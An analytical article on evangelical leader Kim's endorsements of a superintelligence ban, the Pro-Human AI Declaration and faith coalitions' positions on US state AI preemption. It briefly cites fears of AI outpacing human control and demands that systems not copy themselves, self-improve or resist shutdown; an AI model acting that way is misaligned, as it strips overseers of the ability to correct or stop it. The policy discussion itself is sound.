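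It is also unclear to what extent he signed on behalf of the NAE. Reports from Rome give his title as its president, and the association said it was grateful to "represent evangelical perspectives" there. The FLI release describes him only as an evangelical leader and doesn't list an organisation with his name. By contrast, Christian Daily reported that Kristine Torjesen, president of the faith and science group BioLogos, signed the Joint Statement on the group's behalf. None of these accounts mentions a vote by the NAE's board. Kim most likely signed both documents as an individual whose office gave his signature weight.

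### A prohibition with conditions

Both documents leave developers free to build AI for medicine, science and education, and the ban on superintelligence would end if the conditions were met, so Kim was not opposing AI as a whole when he signed. In his 2026 article, he wrote that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". That fairly describes most of what he asked for in Rome, but not the ban, which would stop the development of one kind of system.

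His comment for the Future of Life Institute is also milder than the text he signed. A company could accept every word of the comment, publish ethical parameters and keep building superintelligence. Under the statement, it would have to stop until the public wanted the work and scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Kim's comment mentions neither condition. The harm he described, losing AI's benefits, was also smaller than those in the preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which range from economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction". Still, he accepted nearly the same conditions in two documents on one day, so he is unlikely to have overlooked the stronger wording. He seems to have agreed to the ban but preferred to talk about what AI is for.

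Critics can fairly object that nobody could enforce the statement as it stands. FLI named no agency to impose the ban and no test for lifting it. It also didn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or which public has to agree. Superintelligence is also defined by what a finished system can do, so a developer might not know that a project had reached it until it was too late.

Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed, replied in the launch release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, given that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. On this view, superintelligence would be treated like a new drug, which a company may not sell until it has shown that the drug is safe. The comparison makes the demand sound more ordinary, but drug regulators have laws,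 trials and staff, and they do not ask whether the public wants a medicine. Russell's account explains the statement's safety condition but omits public consent. It is also hard to reconcile with the statement's call for a "prohibition".

A more modest defence of FLI is that the statement, according to its preamble, is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A short text can do that without an enforcement plan, and a detailed plan would probably have driven away many of the signers, since Bannon and Rice, for example, would be unlikely to agree on a regulator.

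Because of that breadth, the signers mean different things by the statement. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to build systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a much stricter requirement than Russell's adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be beyond human understanding or control. If so, no one could ever meet the safety condition. Moore called creating superintelligence immoral as well as dangerous. Kim's comment is closest to Russell's, because he objected to a reckless race and did not say that the goal itself was wrong.

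FLI published a poll with the statement to show that public consent was missing. In it, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, since a person can want more regulation and still want the technology. The 64% figure is better evidence, and it is a clear majority for a position close to the one Kim signed.

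The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and Patheos reported over 91,000 by 12 November. The highest count on FLI's website, from 2026, is 134,015. The statement's own page has shown 71,390, which is probably out of date because it is lower than the November figure. Most of the signatures came from the general public.

By late 2026 no government had imposed the prohibition the statement demanded, and the leading companies were still building more capable systems. But concern had spread within the industry. On 29 July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders issued an appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI,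 Nuclear Arms Races*.

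## AI legislation and the argument from human dignity, 2025–2026

Most of Kim's work on AI law has concerned something more immediate than superintelligence: whether American states may regulate AI at all.

### Two letters on state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop state and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption, but it had no general AI law to replace them. The proposal was part of Donald Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Under it, a state that kept regulating AI could lose money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet service in places that lack it.

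In June, Kim signed a Logos & Sofia Coalition (2025) letter against the plan as president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE). The other signers included an imam at Duke University, the leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and Gabriel Salguero, who was later in Rome with Kim. The NAE put the case to its own members in more theological terms. It said that God made people, not machines, in his image, so technology must serve "that sacred dignity".

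The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. State attorneys general, scores of consumer groups and lawmakers from both parties had objected to it, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Because the opposition was so broad, the result is hard to attribute to the faith leaders.

House Republicans tried again in the autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress almost always passes it. On 24 November, 43 faith leaders, by MacKenzie's count in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, wrote to the leaders of both chambers to object. The letter came from Word & Wisdom (2025), apparently the same coalition under an English version of its name, since nearly all the core signers were the same. Kim signed again, along with nearly 20 rabbis and Mat Staver, founder of the conservative Christian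 legal group Liberty Counsel.

Their main argument was that states should be able to set their own AI policies. People close to a community "are often best positioned to discern its needs", they wrote, and states can try out policies that the whole country may later adopt. They also objected to attaching the measure to a must-pass bill, which would get round the Senate's 99–1 vote. And they feared that if states could not regulate AI, the largest technology companies would in effect govern it themselves.

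The signers, who never mentioned God or Genesis, did want a "strong federal framework". They wanted it to protect children from predatory digital environments, everyone from being depicted in AI-made sexual images, and workers from opaque algorithmic decisions, and to leave states free to try their own policies.

One passage in the letter is hard to reconcile with the call to prohibit superintelligence that Kim had signed a month earlier. The signers wrote, "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it," and told Congress that its task was "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos". A prohibition on superintelligence would halt one kind of progress. Kim may have taken the letter to be about ordinary AI, and people who sign coalition letters rarely choose every word, but it would still have been reasonable to ask him how the two documents fit together.

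The attempt to use the defence bill failed too.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption base their case on the fact that AI products cross state lines. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes in a post quoted in Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). A group of organisations made the fuller case to Congress in January, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026).

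The signers noted that states had introduced hundreds of AI bills. They argued that having to follow many different laws raises a company's compliance costs, which it passes on to customers, and that large firms can absorb these costs more easily than start-ups can. They also thought a patchwork of laws would weaken the United States against its foreign rivals. They asked only for temporary preemption, with existing laws and agencies staying in place while Congress wrote a national framework.

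This answers some of the faith leaders' objections. They had warned that preemption would hand power to big technology companies, but R Street Institute and its allies argued that conflicting state rules shield those companies from competition. They had also appealed to self-government, but a few large states can end up setting rules for people in other states who never voted for the legislators, since a developer that changes its model to satisfy California will probably sell the same model in Ohio.

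The case for overriding state laws first and passing federal legislation later is weaker. Once companies are free of state rules, they have less reason to want federal ones, and "temporary" preemption could stay in force even if the promised legislation never passes. The letter also contains no figures for the costs it describes.

### Where preemption stands

Congress had still passed no law overriding the states' AI rules by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 11 December 2025, Trump had signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD money. The order brought back the financial pressure that the faith leaders had opposed in June 2025, this time without a vote in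 Congress.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard on AI. Under its plan, states could not regulate the development of AI or penalise developers when other people used their models unlawfully, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. States could keep general laws that protect children and consumers. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

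Federal pressure may succeed against state AI laws even if the legal theory behind it fails. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that bills on the most capable AI models stalled or changed in Nebraska, Florida and Utah after the administration intervened, while child safety measures kept advancing.

The leading proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan,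 2026) on 23 July. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal law did. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which should help her proposal. Someone would still have to decide which laws count as more protective.

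A federal floor is close to what Kim's coalition requested in 2025. Without one, the bill would be harder for him to judge, because it would spare the child protection laws his coalition put first but take away some of the states' power over the companies most likely to build superintelligence.

### Chatbots, deepfakes and children

The National Association of Evangelicals says it joined other faith groups before a House hearing on chatbots in asking lawmakers to ensure that algorithms do not reinforce "self-harm, addictive or exploitative patterns". The groups wanted the systems to direct people towards connection and hope instead. The hearing was probably the one that the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) scheduled for 18 November, six days before the letter on the defence bill. To act on this request, lawmakers would still have to decide what a company must test for and what happens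 when its chatbot fails.

The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) makes more definite requests about sexual images. It celebrated the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed by Trump in May 2025, which requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual explicit material once someone reports it. Removal does not compensate the victim, so the NAE also joined the Word & Wisdom coalition in urging Congress to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of AI-made sexual images sue. The coalition based its case on each person's "inherent worth and dignity", an argument that supports the bill directly because the humiliation is itself the injury.

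The NAE has been more cautious about the Kids Online Safety Act, which would strengthen protections for minors under 17, saying only that it is "following" the bill. By March 2026 the bill had become part of a larger House package, the KIDS Act, as the Catholic bishops' conference noted (USCCB, 2026).

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026, Kim signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a much longer list of demands with 33 principles. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition of unions, faith groups, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners had written the declaration in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans.

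One of them, in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is a ban on developing superintelligence, subject to the same conditions of safety and public support that Kim had accepted in October 2025. It was the third time in less than five months that he had endorsed such a ban. The other demands include:

- an off switch for powerful systems, and no designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down;
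- testing of chatbots before release, as with drugs, for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts;
- clear labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work;
- legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for catastrophic harm.

The testing rule adds some of the detail missing from the chatbot letter. Another principle would deny AI systems legal personhood and forbid companies to design systems "such that they deserve personhood". The design ban is odd for anyone who believes that only humans bear God's image, because it implies that a machine could deserve personhood. A Christian can still support the rule, but perhaps not for the reason its wording suggests.

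According to the declaration's website, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have signed. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed again. Other signers include the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The site lists Kim among the individuals, as president of the NAE and a board member of Christianity Today. It does not list the NAE among the organisations, although it does list Johnnie Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders. Kim seems again to have signed for himself rather than for the NAE.

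Some organisations did not accept the principles in full. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main US union federation, said it supported "the spirit" of the principles and added its own demands about workers. Project Liberty Institute wanted more work on the rules about liability and competition.

### Athens and the Moral Compass

The Rome coalition met again in Athens in late May 2026, just after Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI. The participants reaffirmed their joint statement and launched an initiative called Moral Compass. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, the initiative is meant to bring religious and technical communities together, train leaders to understand AI's effects, and develop tools to assess how well AI systems fit ethical and religious values. Kim said he was "thrilled our coalition is growing".

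The plan to measure AI systems is the most concrete part. Gerrit Gong, the Latter-day Saint leader who had presented a version of it in Rome, described its progress in a speech on 26 May. Researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities have formed the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI. They want to test whether AI models portray believers accurately, honestly and respectfully, and to publish a ranking that companies can use to improve. Gong (2026), in *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility*, cited a review of 12,000 papers on bias in language models, fewer than 0.2% of which were mainly about religion. Early tests also found that a new model can show more religious bias than the one it replaces. Gong did not say that the consortium belongs to Moral Compass, but their aims are closely related.

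A sceptic might object that religious universities would be grading AI companies on how kindly their products talk about religion. Gong answered that the tests do not favour one faith over another or belief over unbelief, and do not judge whether a religion is true. This works well enough for accuracy, since a chatbot either describes the Jewish sabbath correctly or doesn't. Respect is harder to test, because an honest history of a church may include things its members find disrespectful.

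Describing religion fairly is also different from behaving ethically, so a model could top the ranking and still encourage a teenager to self-harm. Gong acknowledged that the tests were "not all that needs to be done".

### Kings, Genesis and technology

Kim gave his own reasons for all this activity in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2026. The argument of Kim runs roughly as follows:

1. In the ancient Near East, the idea of being a god's image served to legitimise the power of kings.
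2. Genesis gives this royal dignity to everyone, "man and woman, slave and sovereign".
3. A person's worth therefore does not depend on power or rank.
4. The point of technology is to elevate human worth, so AI should serve people.
5. Markets alone will not protect "children, truth or human dignity", so public policy has to set limits, and faith communities should have a say in it.

The history is sound. Tutankhamun's name means "living image" of the Egyptian god Amun, and Assyrian court writers called their kings the image of a god. The Hebrew word for "image" in Genesis 1 is related to the Assyrian one. In the same passage God gives humans rule over the animals, which also sounds like a king's role. Kim's doctorate covered the ancient Near East, so it seems reasonable to infer that he drew on it. But many biblical scholars read the passage this way, so he could have learned this reading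 in seminary.

The later steps of Kim's argument need more than Genesis. A reader could accept the whole account of ancient kings and still think that competition and ordinary consumer law will keep AI useful to people. Kim's case for regulation therefore also depends on his claim about markets. To argue for a role for churches, he adds that religious traditions have "spent millennia on exactly those concerns".

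The long extract of the article on TaxProf Blog contains no call to prohibit superintelligence. In it, Kim described the Rome document by its five principles, as the NAE had done, but left out its red line. He had endorsed that demand in March, but made a milder case to the newspaper's readers.

### How far the argument reaches

Christians have never agreed on what the image of God is. According to Carvalho's *What Is (Artificial) Intelligence?*, they have identified it with rationality, the capacity to love or human righteousness before the Fall. Carvalho quotes the biblical scholar David Clines, who called the term "exceedingly open-ended" and thought people had too easily made it serve contemporary ideas.

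Kim does some of what Clines complained about, though he at least starts from what the phrase meant to ancient people. His reading also has an advantage on AI. If the image of God were intelligence, a machine that reasoned better than people would seem to have a better claim to it, and people with severe intellectual disabilities a worse one. A rank that God confers does not depend on ability. Kim's former church in Boston had given much the same reason for its disability ministry.

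But a royal reading can support more than one attitude to technology. Because kings rule, a Christian engineer might take humanity's royal rank as permission to build the most powerful machines possible. In their 2019 statement, the Southern Baptists drew on the same doctrine and told Christians not to fear any technological development. More recently, in *Building hope in the age of AI*, Leamer compared AI to the printing press and the microphone and urged the church to ask how it could use AI to spread the gospel. Leamer is a former fellow of the R Street Institute, the think tank behind the letter for preemption. He did not discuss preemption in that article, but believers who share Kim's view of human worth could support or oppose it.

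The main weakness of dignity as a guide to legislation is that it explains why a deepfake victim deserves a remedy, but not whether Sacramento or Washington should write the rules for AI developers. On that question, the faith leaders had to rely on ordinary political claims about local knowledge and the power of large companies, which a critic can dispute without denying anyone's dignity. The doctrine's historical record is also mixed. Kim wrote that it had shaped "the most consequential moral arguments in Western history", yet many Christian slaveholders professed it, as did the evangelicals who stayed away from the civil rights movement, an absence Kim has regretted.

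Kim in effect replies that he never expected the doctrine to be enough on its own. He described the Rome principles as "the groundwork necessary for further discussion" and said a statement was "only a beginning". That is a reasonable defence, but it means someone has to argue for each law separately.

A person who does not believe in God has no reason to accept that Genesis settles what humans are worth. Kim pointed out that there are more than six billion people of faith, but many of them, including most Hindus and Buddhists, do not treat Genesis as scripture. The coalition has responded by letting people reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In Athens, Gong cited a Jewish teaching about the soul and an Islamic one about a moral bond between God and all humanity. The Pro-Human AI Declaration says that AI should serve humanity, "not the reverse".

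Some evidence suggests that this appeals to the wider public. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely US voters, 80% preferred a vision of AI under human control, while 10% chose fast development with light rules. The choice was rather uneven, because the more popular option also included privacy, accountability and protection for children. On a separate question about the superintelligence ban, 69% agreed with it and 9% disagreed.

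If so many people can reach Kim's conclusions without Genesis, his appeal to it may be useful mainly for persuading evangelicals. It may also help others see a problem with basing human worth on intelligence, even if they reject his solution. Believers and unbelievers have agreed on human dignity before. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights affirms that all people are equal in dignity without mentioning God.
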